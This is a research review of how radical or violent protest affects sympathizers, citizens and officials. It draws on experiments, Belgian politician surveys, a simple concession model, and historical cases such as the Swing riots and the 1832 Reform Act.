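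People who registered just after the riot were more likely than those who registered just before to be Black, to live near the riot and to choose the Democratic Party. A survey under way during the riot showed no change in Black residents' ideology or their views on education spending. The researchers concluded that the riot had probably worked mainly by bringing new people into politics, and less by changing people's views.

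In the 2004 elections, people who had registered just after the riot voted about as regularly as those who had registered just before it. So a sudden event can have a lasting effect on participation, at least when taking part is as easy as voting.

This is good evidence that something mobilized people near the riot, but weaker evidence that radical action mobilizes sympathizers. Voter records don't show whether someone shared the rioters' demands, so the researchers used race and address as rough proxies.

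They also couldn't separate the riot's effect from the effects of related events, such as the acquittal and any attempts by politicians to register angry residents. They point out that people elsewhere in California saw the beating and the trial on television but did not change how they voted. But a verdict about the Los Angeles police may have mattered most to people in Los Angeles, and it might have led many of them to register even without a riot.

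There is also no comparison with a peaceful protest, which might have brought out as many voters with far less harm. *Do political protests mobilize voters?* cites research showing that protests by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, raised the local Republican vote. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes a study of 3,053 American counties that found the protests after George Floyd's murder ultimately moved the 2020 presidential vote toward the Democrats. Most of those protests were peaceful, and a change in vote share could come from new voters or from existing voters who switched parties.

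A movement that gets more of its supporters to vote can still lose if it gets even more of its opponents to vote. Omar Wasow linked violent protests in the 1960s to a shift among white voters toward the Republicans.

### Likely supporters who disapprove

If riots mobilize people who identify with the rioters, we might expect those people to approve of them. McLaren and Walker (2024), in *By Any Means Necessary?*, tested this with 1,563 Black and 1,435 white Americans. Some participants read an article about climate change. The rest read that a white police officer in St. Louis had killed an unarmed Black man, and that protesters had responded in one of four ways:

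- they marched in a park;
- they marched and then blocked a highway exit;
- they marched and looted the store where the shooting took place;
- they marched and set fire to the police headquarters.

Nobody was hurt in any of the protests. Black and white participants both considered the march and the highway blockade equally justified and reasonable, but approved much less of looting and burning. Black participants' pride in the protesters was around 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale for the march and the blockade, and around 0.4 for the looting and burning. Their shame and embarrassment rose by about ten percentage points. Both rose more among white participants, whose embarrassment increased by nearly 30 points for looting.

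White people's reactions also depended on their racial resentment, a survey measure of how far they think Black Americans make unfair demands. Those with low resentment approved less of looting and burning than of marching. Those with high resentment disliked the march so much that burning down a police station made little difference. This resembles the fracking experiment, where the most supportive people reacted most. A radical flank may therefore have little effect on committed opponents because they have little support to withdraw.

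Participation also depends on whether people think it will achieve anything. Reading about any of the protests made White participants slightly more confident that Black Lives Matter would advance racial equality, and the burning had the largest effect, at 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black participants started out more confident, but none of the protests raised their confidence further, so the experiment gives no sign that radical action made likely supporters more hopeful.

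McLaren and Walker say that their findings contradict those from Los Angeles, and suggest that Black participants may have identified less with the protesters because the photographs hid the protesters' race. But the experiment measured approval, while the Los Angeles study measured voter registration, which is closer to responsiveness. A resident of South Central Los Angeles could have felt ashamed of the looting and still registered to vote the same week, perhaps because the riot showed how bad things had become. The participants in the experiment also lived all over the country and read about an invented killing.

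Approval dropped sharply when protesters destroyed or stole property, but not when they blockaded a highway. Evidence that violence alienates a movement's own supporters may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to nonviolent disruption such as a sit-in or a roadblock.

### Opponents who moved

*Protest movements involving limited violence can sometimes be effective* (Shuman, Hasan-Aslih and colleagues, 2022) found that opponents of Black Lives Matter were not the hardest people to win over after the protests of 2020. This is evidence against the idea that radicals rouse the base but lose everyone else. The study sorted American counties into those with no protests, only nonviolent protests, or both nonviolent and violent protests, and matched them to surveys. The largest policy survey had 43,924 respondents.

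Conservatives in relatively liberal areas were more supportive of the movement's main policy goals, such as police reform, if their county had seen a mix of violent and nonviolent protests. The protests were not associated with lower prejudice against Black Americans among liberals or conservatives. So if the protests changed these conservatives' views on policy, it probably wasn't by making them more sympathetic.

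In the University of Groningen's *Protest movements with limited violence can sometimes be effective*, Shuman argues that protests need to disrupt everyday life somewhat, because people will then support concessions so that their lives can return to normal. This looks like the threat mechanism acting on citizens instead of officials. It would also mean that people became more responsive to the protesters' demands without approving of the protests.

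The study can't show that the violence caused the difference. Counties with both kinds of protest probably differ from counties with only peaceful ones in many ways, including size and policing, and conservatives who choose to live in liberal cities may be unusual. But some experimental evidence supports the general pattern. According to *The Radical Flank*, earlier research by Shuman found that nonviolent action that breaks the usual rules was especially good at persuading people who resisted a movement's goals, but did not have this effect on sympathizers. One likely reason is that sympathizers already supported those goals, so their views had little room to improve, though their behavior could still have changed.

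### What repeated failure does to supporters

Most of these studies look at reactions to a single protest or a short wave of them. Movements last for years, and how supporters respond to one protest may depend on what happened after the previous ones. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, explored this with a computer simulation of 1,000 protesters. All of them start out active and using conventional tactics, and then go through the same cycle 10,000 times:

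1. An authority announces that the latest protest has succeeded or failed.
2. After a failure, some protesters decide that it was really a success, perhaps because it helped to build the movement. This is easier for people who are more committed.
3. Protesters hear what their contacts think, and can change their minds if enough of them see a success.
4. Each protester's attitudes change in response. The model tracks how detached they feel from the movement, how inclined they are to switch tactics, how moral the issue seems to them and how much energy they have for it.
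5. They decide whether to protest next time, and whether to use conventional or radical tactics.

Protesters stay at home if their detachment score is higher than the average of their other three scores. Suppose someone scores 6 for detachment, 3 for switching tactics, 7 for morality and 5 for energy. The last three average 5, which is below 6, so this person drops out despite caring a great deal about the issue. If they last favored radical tactics, the researchers call them a latent radical, meaning they would use radical tactics if they returned.

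In this model, when the authority announced failure 80% of the time and protesters found it hard to see failures as successes, 79% ended up as latent radicals, who favored radical tactics but were inactive, and 14% kept protesting by conventional means. When the authority announced failure only 20% of the time and protesters could easily reinterpret it, most of those who were inactive still favored conventional tactics. Active protesters who stuck to radical tactics never exceeded 4% of the population. Failure in the model therefore changes what most people would be willing to do far more than it increases radical protest.

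The researchers based the model's psychological assumptions on nine experiments with 1,663 people, who imagined using conventional or radical tactics and then learned that their movement had succeeded or failed. Failure made people more likely to endorse radical tactics. It also made them more likely to stop identifying with the movement, particularly if they had imagined using radical tactics. Radical action that wins no concessions might therefore drive its participants away from the movement.

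The simulation has no radical flank for moderates to react to, and nobody new joins, so it can't be used to predict whether a blockade would bring in recruits. It does suggest a reason to be careful with evidence from real movements. If participation falls while support for radical tactics rises, years of failure could have caused both, and the radicals may not have driven people away. A poll of sympathizers could also make a movement look more militant while attendance at its meetings is falling.

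### How far the claim holds

Radical action can clearly produce strong feelings among sympathizers, but many of those feelings are negative when the action is violent. There is much less evidence on how sympathizers feel about disruptive tactics. The highway blockade suggests that they may tolerate disruption, but it doesn't show that disruption inspires them.

Radical action's most plausible benefit for intentions is making some sympathizers more willing to help moderate groups. The British experiment supports this, and the American one is compatible with it. This would be a positive radical flank effect, but not quite the benefit that defenders of radical action usually promise, because the radicals themselves lose support and the movement as a whole may not gain any.

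The evidence that radical action mobilizes sympathizers is strongest for voting, but it comes from a deadly riot that differed greatly from the tactics most movements are considering. Whether radical action leads sympathizers to join or donate is mostly untested. Haines's figures on civil rights funding at least record actual donations, and the membership records of newer movements, including the groups protesting against AI companies, could show whether people join after a blockade. It would be most useful to compare those sign-ups with sign-ups after a peaceful march that received similar news coverage, because any well-publicized protest might have attracted the same recruits.

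## Do officials react differently from citizens when shown the same protest?

Officials may react to a protest differently from citizens because they have to decide what to do about it and most want to be re-elected. The best test would be to show both groups the same protest and ask them the same questions. But politicians are hard to recruit, and experiments on them often include no citizens for comparison.

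Druckman, Manekin and colleagues describe an exception in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest* (2025). They ran parallel experiments on American citizens, people affiliated with civic organizations, and public officials. Participants read about protests over policy, and the researchers varied whether the protesters were violent and whether they were Black or white. Violent protests drew disapproval but also generated policy responsiveness, regardless of the protesters' race.

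Approval and responsiveness can therefore move in opposite directions, as defenders of radical action have long argued. We can't yet conclude from this result that officials differ from citizens, because the paper's abstract does not report the three groups separately. If only the officials became more responsive, the likeliest explanation would be the threat mechanism, since they would have to deal with the next riot. If citizens became more responsive too, the explanation must also apply to them. They may take violence as a sign that a problem is serious, or they may want concessions so that life can return to normal, as Shuman suggested about the 2020 protests. Officials might then be responding to violence for the same reasons as everyone else.

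When the protests were nonviolent, Black protesters received less approval than white protesters, but only the Black protesters made officials more responsive on policy. The political scientist LaGina Gause offers a possible explanation, summarized in *Asymmetric Responsiveness* (Leuschner 2024). She argues that minorities tend to have fewer resources and face a higher risk of harsh policing, so legislators can infer from their protests that they care a great deal about the issue. This would be an example of the signal mechanism.

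Bias may also explain this result. Manekin and Mitts (2022) found in *Effective for Whom?* that people see the same nonviolent protest as more violent when an ethnic minority stages it. If participants saw the peaceful Black protesters as somewhat threatening, they may have reacted much as they did to actual violence, with less approval and more willingness to respond.

### National politicians and an asylum march

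*Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) studied only politicians. The 269 participants were 251 members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments, 12 ministers and six party leaders. Of the politicians contacted, 65% took part. In the spring of 2015, researchers visited the participants in their Brussels offices and showed each of them two fictional television reports about a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

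The experiment tested an idea from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protesters impress people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave reason that each of these tells a politician something about the electorate:

- Worthy behavior suggests that respectable citizens support the demand.
- Unity makes clear what they want.
- A large crowd suggests that many others agree.
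- Commitment suggests that the protesters care enough to remember the issue when they vote.

This is a detailed version of the signal mechanism.

Each feature had a weak and a strong version, and each politician saw two clips that differed on every feature. After each clip, the politicians answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two measured how important they found the protest, two whether they sympathized and agreed with the protesters, and two whether they would consider taking a public stance or formal action, such as asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points the strong version of each feature added. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

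| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 500 people, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Unity | Some marched about asylum, others for peace in Syria | Everyone made the same demand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, scuffles and arrests | A calm march | 0.03* | 0.38 | 0.12* |
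| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, with another planned | 0.18* | 0.11* | 0.16* |

The number of protesters and their unity affected all three outcomes. Violence made the politicians agree less with the protesters but had no clear effect on whether they would act. Druckman and colleagues found a stronger result, that violence increased responsiveness.

The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.33 for the effect of a calm march, compared with a violent one, on intended action. Violence could therefore have reduced intended action by up to a third of a point, but it's unlikely to have increased it by more than a tenth. If broken windows make national politicians more willing to act, the effect must be very small, at least for a march like this one.

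Violence also seems to have put these politicians off less than radical tactics put off ordinary Americans. In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by about 16% of the scale's length. The equivalent figure for the Belgian politicians is about 4%. This comparison is very rough because dousing meat trucks with blood is stranger than breaking a shop window, and because half of the politicians' score reflected whether they agreed with the demonstrators, whose central demand was the same in every clip.

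Politicians are probably harder to persuade than citizens, because they already have firm opinions. Wouters and Walgrave calculated how different kinds of politician would respond to the march. A French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist who strongly favored asylum seekers scored 9.5 out of 10 on intended action, while a politician with the opposite characteristics scored 2.2. A march strong on all four of Tilly's features scored 5.3 on average, and one weak on all four scored 4.2. So the choice of which politician to approach could matter several times more than how strong the march was on those features.

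Wouters and Walgrave also checked whether some politicians reacted more strongly than others to the features of the march. They tested 48 combinations of protest features and politicians' characteristics and found no statistically significant differences. They conclude that left-wing and right-wing politicians interpret protests in much the same way. But detecting a difference between two groups takes far more people than detecting an overall effect, so an experiment on 269 politicians could easily have missed one.

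### Local politicians and a squat

A larger experiment did find a difference between left-wing and right-wing politicians. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, surveyed 1,003 mayors, aldermen and councilors in Flanders and Brussels. Each read one short description of a protest in their own municipality against the shortage of affordable housing. In the peaceful version, the protesters chanted in the streets. In the disruptive version, some squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbors. Leuschner also varied the number of protesters (10 or 500) and whether their demand was specific (turning a vacant office into housing) or vague (resolving the housing crisis).

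The politicians then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to react in each of six ways. They could combine reactions, such as sending the police and inviting the protesters to a meeting. The wording of the demand made no clear difference to any of the six ratings. The table shows the effects of the other two features, again with asterisks for effects that weren't statistically significant.

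| Reaction | Peaceful instead of disruptive | 500 protesters instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the demands | +0.38 | +0.06* |
| Suggest a meeting | +0.20 | +0.04* |
| Raise the issue within the party | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Avoid a hasty response | +0.05* | −0.18 |
| Want police to secure the location | −0.96 | +0.44 |
| Want disruptive protesters arrested | −0.68 | +0.27 |

Politicians were most responsive to peaceful protest. The squat increased their desire for police much more than it reduced their willingness to engage. Some of the effect on arrests was to be expected, because nobody in the peaceful version had done anything to be arrested for. If their answers are honest, even politicians who read about a squat by ten people with a vague demand were still fairly likely to listen, rating their likelihood at about 5.3 out of 7.

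In both Belgian experiments, only some of the protesters caused trouble: the news report mentioned a group of troublemakers, and Leuschner described "a fraction of the protesters" as squatting. The politicians still became less sympathetic to the demonstrators as a whole, or less willing to meet them. This looks like assimilation, and it may be the closest these experiments come to testing a radical flank, but neither protest included a separate moderate organization that could distance itself from the troublemakers. A city councilor who would cancel a meeting with a crowd that includes squatters might still meet a tenants' association that had condemned them.

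#### The exception on the left

Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful protesters. Leuschner placed politicians on an 11-point scale from left to right. By her estimates, peaceful behavior raised willingness to listen by almost nothing for a politician at 2 and by about 0.65 points for one at 10. Left-wing politicians were a clear exception only in their willingness to listen. Like their colleagues on the right, they were more inclined to want police at the location if there was a squat.

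Leuschner's explanation is that politicians respond to protesters they think might vote for them. After the politicians described their reactions, she asked what percentage of the protesters they thought were their own voters. The average guess was 33% for the peaceful protest and 25% for the squat. Politicians on the left gave similar figures for both, perhaps because they associate squatting with the left.

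Another explanation she considers is that left-wing politicians were already so willing to listen that peaceful behavior couldn't increase their willingness. She finds this less convincing because they were more willing to listen to a large protest than to a small one, so their willingness could still increase.

The evidence about voters has two weaknesses. Politicians on the right saw a bigger difference between the two protests, but the gap between left and right was only marginally significant. And because the question about voters came last, politicians may have decided how to react and then guessed a figure that justified it. Leuschner replies that this makes little difference in practice, but it would matter a good deal to protesters. If politicians respond because they see potential voters, squatters could win over a skeptical mayor by showing that they live and vote in the town. That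 proof won't help if politicians respond because they share the protesters' views and only then assume that the protesters vote for them.

Leuschner's other experiment fits either interpretation. In *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, 1,124 local politicians in Sweden read about protests over school budgets. They were more responsive when they agreed with the protesters' demands, and agreement had the largest effect on politicians on the left. There was no evidence that the politicians favored protesters who resembled them in age, gender or migration background. Those who thought protests were not useful for political decisions, most of them on the right, were the least responsive, even to right-wing protesters.

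Sympathetic officials, like sympathetic citizens, may react differently from the rest, so an average for all officials can hide the reactions of the few who matter most to a movement. If a protest group needs only one sympathetic alderman to put housing on the agenda, for example, the average alderman's view of squatting matters little to the group.

### Why the experiments disagree

Violence increased policy responsiveness in one experiment and had no clear effect on intended action in another, while a squat, a milder tactic, reduced responsiveness in the third. This would be surprising if officials simply disliked protesters more as their tactics became more severe. Several differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

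The researchers' choice of questions probably matters most. Listening to protesters and meeting them are forms of contact, and an official may refuse contact with people who have broken the law but still change the policy they complained about. An official might prefer to announce a new housing plan without mentioning the squatters, to avoid seeming to reward them. Avoiding contact can't explain everything, though, since the squat also made Belgian politicians less likely to raise the issue within their own party, which wouldn't have required contact with the squatters.

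The severity of the protest may also matter. Under the definitions used here, the squat was disruptive, while the broken windows and scuffles at the asylum march were mildly violent. If officials respond to violence because they fear more of it, a serious riot might frighten them even though ten people in an empty house or a few broken windows wouldn't. But such a threshold is speculation until someone shows officials the whole range of tactics in one experiment.

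The studies disagree about crowd size partly because they tested different scales. A march of 500 was the small protest in Wouters and Walgrave's study and the large one in Leuschner's. Five hundred people would be an extraordinary crowd in most Belgian municipalities, but a member of the national parliament might barely notice them. Faced with the larger march, Leuschner's politicians were less inclined to hold back and more inclined to talk to their party, but no more willing to meet the protesters. She suggests that meeting such a large group may have seemed impractical.

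Local politicians also have different responsibilities from national ones. Belgian mayors must maintain public order, so a protest is a practical problem for them as well as a sign of what voters want. This may be why a larger protest made local politicians want more police as well as more discussion. Leuschner found the demand for more police because she asked about policing. Wouters and Walgrave asked only about favorable reactions, so they would have missed any increase in support for a crackdown among members of parliament after a violent march.

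The choice of topic probably also made the effects smaller, according to Wouters and Walgrave, who think protests on newer issues can change politicians' minds more. Asylum is a national issue on which Belgian parties had fixed positions long before the experiment. Local governments in Belgium have power over housing, so a councilor who reads about a housing protest can imagine acting on it.

Wouters and Walgrave found that politicians were less willing to act when some of the marchers were there for a different reason, peace in Syria. Hardly anyone in Belgian politics would object to that demand, so Wouters and Walgrave conclude that confusion made the politicians less willing. A radical group that brings its own demand to a moderate group's march could have the same effect, whatever officials think of its tactics. It is less clear that this applies to groups that protest separately, each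 with a consistent message.

### From answers to conduct

Wouters and Walgrave acknowledge that people, and certainly politicians, don't always do what they say they will. They defend asking about intentions by arguing that politicians plan most of their public actions carefully, so they usually form an intention before they act. A stated intention is therefore a useful sign of what a politician might do, though many intentions don't lead to action.

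Politicians also know how they are supposed to answer. Leuschner notes that local politicians regard responsiveness to citizens as a virtue in their job, and the three responsive reactions averaged 5.3 out of 7 across all versions of her protest. We shouldn't conclude that most Belgian councilors would really invite ten strangers to a meeting. But if they exaggerate by the same amount in every version, the differences between versions stay the same. For example, if each politician adds one point, true scores of 4.0 for the squat and 4.4 for the peaceful protest become 5.0 and 5.4, which still differ by 0.4.

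Politicians probably don't exaggerate equally for both protests, because few of them want to admit that disruption would work on them. If they add a full point for the peaceful protest but only half a point for the squat, the same true scores become 5.4 and 4.5, and the measured gap more than doubles. Leuschner recognized this risk and tried to reduce it by making the disruption mild and limiting it to some of the protesters. She also observes that disruption can sometimes put so much pressure on politicians that they have to respond, even if few would say so when asked.

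The Belgian politicians had a further reason to be on their guard, because each saw two clips about the same asylum march, one after the other, with instructions explaining that events had developed differently. Someone who watched a calm march and then a violent one could easily guess that the researchers were interested in violence. Leuschner showed each politician only one protest, partly to avoid this.

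An imagined protest also doesn't block an official's streets, bring complaints from shopkeepers, or raise the prospect of another blockade next week. These experiments are therefore better suited to studying the signal mechanism than the threat mechanism. The closest Wouters and Walgrave came to a threat was the announcement of another march, which had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes, but officials have little reason to fear a second peaceful march. An experiment that found no benefit from disruption would tell us little about a campaign that keeps a city center closed for a month.

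Even a politician who sincerely intends to help may be unable to. Belgian parties have a lot of control over their members, as Leuschner points out, and lobbyists and opponents also react to real protests. Most of the responses in these experiments are forms of attention, such as a meeting or a parliamentary question. Leuschner's original research plan used the word "concessions" for listening to protesters, meeting them and persuading party colleagues to hear them. Her paper more accurately describes these as early steps toward making policy, since none of them would change a law or a budget.

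Records of what officials have done avoid some of these problems, although other events can also influence officials' actions. One study of votes in the US House during the civil rights era, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are peaceful or violent protests more effective?* (2018), found that peaceful protests made legislators vote more liberally and violent ones made them vote more conservatively. This fits Leuschner's results better than Druckman and colleagues' results.

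Everyone in the Belgian experiments was a politician, and nearly all of them had to win elections. Wouters and Walgrave, like Leuschner, explain their results by supposing that politicians see a crowd as potential votes. An appointed regulator or a company's chief executive doesn't depend on voters, and might respond more to the quality of the protesters' arguments or the damage another disruption would cause. For example, the national politicians' lack of interest in the marchers' commitment may be a poor guide to how a company would react to protesters who promise to return every week.

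## What have governments, legislators and funders done when they feared escalation?

The politicians in the Belgian experiments were responding to an imagined protest, which gave them nothing to fear. Officials facing real protests sometimes have reason to fear escalation, and historical records show how they responded, but rarely why. A minister who gives way after a riot may have feared another riot, learned something about voters, or intended to give way all along. We would expect the threat and signal mechanisms to produce different patterns, which we can compare with the record.

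### Fear and information

The threat mechanism can work even if officials think nobody else agrees with the protesters. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) summarizes a theory of democratization that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built on this mechanism. In their theory, discontented people usually find it hard to organize, so rulers seldom face a serious risk of revolution. Widespread riots show that people have temporarily overcome this difficulty. Rulers could promise better policies, but nobody would trust them to keep the promise once the riots ended, so they extend the vote, which is harder to take back.

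*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) treats protest as a signal to a political leader, who uses its size to estimate what citizens know and want. Size is an imperfect signal because some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, in order to manipulate the leader, while moderates who barely care stay home. Only moderates who care enough to act give the leader useful information, so the leader discounts the extremists and changes the policy only if the estimated number of active moderates is high enough.

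Suppose the leader will change course if more than 500 active moderates turn out. At a march of 1,000 people, the leader expects 300 extremists, estimates that the other 700 are moderates, and changes course. If 200 known extremists join the march, the estimate is still 700. But if their presence makes the leader suspect that 600 of the original 1,000 are extremists, the estimate falls to 400 and the leader doesn't change course. So a radical flank doesn't help the moderates by making the crowd larger, and it can hurt them by making them harder to recognize.

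Disruption might sometimes strengthen the signal that a protest sends, though. If protests by less privileged people carry more weight because protesting is harder for them, as Gause's argument suggests, a sit-in that ends in arrests might also show officials how much people care. The leader in Lohmann's model would still want to know whether those people were extremists who would have accepted arrest anyway. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress, argues that focused demands are more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones.

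| | Threat mechanism | Signal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective protest | Costly to officials and likely to recur | Draws many moderates |
| Effect of violence | Helps if a concession would end it | Little effect, or harmful |
| Officials most likely to respond | Those exposed to the disruption | Those unsure what voters want |
| Wider support for the demand | Unnecessary | Essential |

### A simple model of concessions

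The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An official who faces a disruptive campaign concedes if

(p0 − p1) × L > K + R

where:

- p0 is the chance of further disruption if the official refuses;
- p1 is the chance of further disruption after a concession;
- L is the loss that further disruption would cause;
- K is the cost of the concession itself;
- R is the cost of seeming to reward the radicals, for instance because other groups might copy them.

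Suppose L is 100, p0 is 0.3 and p1 is 0.1. A concession then reduces the expected loss by (0.3 − 0.1) × 100 = 20. If K is 12 and R is 5, conceding causes a loss of 17, which is less than 20, so the official concedes. If R is 10 instead, conceding causes a loss of 22 and the official refuses.

In this model, an official who fears escalation will concede only if they also believe that conceding would make it less likely. If the radicals would carry on regardless, p0 equals p1 and the official gains nothing by conceding. A group that wants to use the threat mechanism therefore needs a demand that officials can meet and a credible promise to stop when they do.

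Moderates can help by lowering R. An official who refuses the radicals at R = 10 might make the same concession to a moderate group at R = 5, because conceding to moderates looks less like rewarding disruption. That would be a positive radical flank effect, but the deal only works if it also satisfies the radicals or draws away enough of their supporters to reduce the disruption.

Information about voters changes K. If a protest reveals that the policy is more popular than the official thought, K might fall from 12 to 8. Even at R = 10, conceding then costs 18, and the official concedes. A protest can therefore work through both fear and information, so it is hard to tell from a concession alone which one mattered.

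Officials can also choose repression, such as mass arrests or force. If repression costs C and reduces the chance of disruption to p2, its net benefit is (p0 − p2) × L − C. With p2 at 0.15 and C at 8, this is 15 − 8 = 7. Conceding at R = 5 has a net benefit of 20 − 17 = 3, so the official represses the protest. If repression would anger bystanders and reduce the chance of disruption only to 0.25, it has a net benefit of 5 − 8 = −3, and the official concedes.

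Protesters who use violence may make it riskier for a government to refuse their demands, but they can also make repression easier. Chenoweth and Schock note that people tend to see state violence as much more legitimate when it is used against violent opponents than against unarmed ones. A more frightening protest might therefore bring more concessions in one country and more arrests in another.

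### Votes in Congress

McAdam and Su (2002), in *The War at Home*, tested both mechanisms on protests against the Vietnam War. They examined how protests reported in *The New York Times* related over time to congressional votes on the war between 1965 and 1973, looking separately at the pace of congressional action and at whether the votes favored peace.

| Type of protest | Outcome | Threat prediction | Signal prediction | Result |
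|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or destructive | Pro-peace voting | Rises | Falls | Rose |
| Violent or destructive | Pace of action | Rises | Falls | Fell |
| Large demonstrations | Pro-peace voting | – | Rises | Fell |
| Large demonstrations | Pace of action | – | Rises | Rose |

Neither mechanism fits the whole pattern. Results were also mixed for a third possibility, that protests changed public opinion, which then changed the votes.

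The peace movement could win a higher share of votes in Congress but fewer votes in total. Suppose Congress would normally hold 20 votes on the war in a year and eight of them, or 40%, would favor peace. If violent protest raised the share to 50% but cut the number of votes to 14, only seven would favor peace. Both effects could occur without any legislator changing position if congressional leaders postponed close votes during unrest and the votes that went ahead were ones the peace side was already likely to win.

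This study only weakly separates fear from other causes, because events in the war could have affected both protesters and legislators. The 1970 invasion of Cambodia, for example, set off campus unrest and also gave senators their own reasons to restrict the war.

#### Civil rights protests and the House

The study of US House votes that Marginal Revolution quoted, *Does Hate Drive Out Hate?* (Nyéki 2018), has a stronger design because it compared each congressional district with itself over time. Lasting differences between districts, such as the conservatism of the South, therefore can't explain the results. After peaceful protests, votes became more liberal only on civil rights, but after violent protests they became more conservative on welfare as well.

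The changes were larger in districts where a new representative had replaced the old one. This suggests that the changes came partly through elections, whereas under the threat mechanism we might expect frightened incumbents to change their own votes. The changes were also larger in districts with a higher share of white residents. Nyéki takes this as evidence for the signal mechanism, since white voters could have learned something from the protests that Black voters already knew.

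Nyéki's later results give weaker evidence that violence backfired than the 2018 paper did. *Does Nonviolence Work?* (Nyéki, 2020), a set of slides from a January 2020 talk, reports that violent protests had no effect, apart from possible harm on crime bills, and that peaceful protests moved votes to the left on both civil rights and welfare. In both versions, violence did not win concessions in House votes.

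Even this doesn't rule out fear. Comparing districts works best for detecting local reactions and would tend to miss one that all districts shared. A wave of riots could have alarmed representatives throughout the country, including those whose own districts were calm.

Winning votes in the House also doesn't guarantee a change in the law. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), most civil rights bills before the 1960s died in Senate committees under powerful segregationist chairmen from the South, and others passed with amendments that made them largely useless, as in 1957. A protest could therefore sway the average representative and still fail to change the law if it didn't also sway the few senators who could block a bill.

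### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

The strongest evidence for the threat mechanism comes from nineteenth-century England. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. In many small constituencies, a wealthy patron effectively chose the members.

In August 1830, landless farm laborers began to riot in Kent over poverty, low wages and the machines that were replacing them. By the following spring the riots had spread across much of southern and eastern England. Rioters burned haystacks and farmhouses, smashed threshing machines and extorted money, and landowners received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". A new Whig government under Earl Grey proposed to extend the vote to more property holders and to give seats to the industrial cities. The general election of 1831 was in effect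 a referendum on this plan.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831, adjusting for earlier election results and local conditions. Each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the pro-reform share.

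The average pro-reform share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots can explain about half of this rise. A simpler calculation gives about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 percentage points per riot, that accounts for 4.5 of the 13.7 points.

This case is unusually good evidence of fear because the rioters were not campaigning for parliamentary reform, and Aidt and Franck found little sign that reformers had organized them. A landowner who saw a barn burn therefore learned a good deal about what angry laborers could do but little about the demand for reform. The signal mechanism is a less natural explanation here than in studies where protesters demand the policy that officials later adopt.

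Other local conditions could still have caused both the riots and the votes, so Aidt and Franck ran several checks. Places that later had riots were not unusually favorable to reform in the 1830 election, before the riots spread. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, which suggests that people responded to riots near them.

The first riots broke out in the village of Sevenoaks, and news of them then traveled along the roads. A constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks predicted how many riots it would have, but should have had little to do with its politics. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using only the differences in rioting that this distance predicted. This estimate was about five times as large, enough to explain the entire rise in pro-reform seats.

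The larger estimate needs some caution because places near Sevenoaks were also near London and may have differed in other ways. Aidt and Franck controlled for connections to London, farming patterns and several other geographic features. When they also controlled for latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks no longer strongly predicted the riots, although the effect on votes remained statistically significant.

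#### Concessions and repression together

The government also sent troops against the rioters and set up special courts in some counties, so voters might have rewarded the Whigs for restoring order. Whigs did better in counties where judges gave convicted rioters harsher sentences, but worse in counties with a special court. Accounting for both didn't reduce the estimated effect of the riots.

The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the rioters didn't get the vote. The new voters were mainly better-off householders and tenants. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters and patrons may have hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. If so, violence by one group won a concession for another that seemed safer to deal with.

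#### Members of Parliament

The same researchers, Aidt and Franck, found a different pattern among politicians. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines the March 1831 vote in which the House of Commons approved the general principle of the Reform Bill by 302 to 301. Rural riots made no difference to how members voted. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful public agitation had more. Some members also had selfish reasons to support the bill, particularly if their counties would gain seats.

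The margin was so narrow that small influences could have been decisive. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without the combination of urban unrest, peaceful agitation and self-interest. Fear may have helped the bill pass, but we can't credit the result to fear alone.

Distance may explain why the rural riots affected voters but not members of Parliament. Most members lived outside the constituencies they represented, and most had a home in London, so they would often have heard about barn burnings secondhand. Voters and patrons in the countryside were more likely to know the owner of a burned barn or to worry that their own would be next.

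Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He may not have been acting out of fear, since the Whig leaders had favored limited reform long before the riots, partly because they believed in it and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Warning of revolution was also a good way to persuade lords who disliked reform. Statements like Grey's show that officials found the threat useful to mention, but they may not show why officials acted.

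Fear had a less direct effect in the bill's final stage. When the Lords held out and Grey resigned in May 1832, riots broke out in the cities of the Midlands and the North. King William IV then promised to appoint new lords, if necessary, to pass the bill, and the Tories in the House of Lords gave way to keep their majority. The king's promise threatened them more immediately than the riots did, so if the riots made them give way, it was probably by alarming the king.

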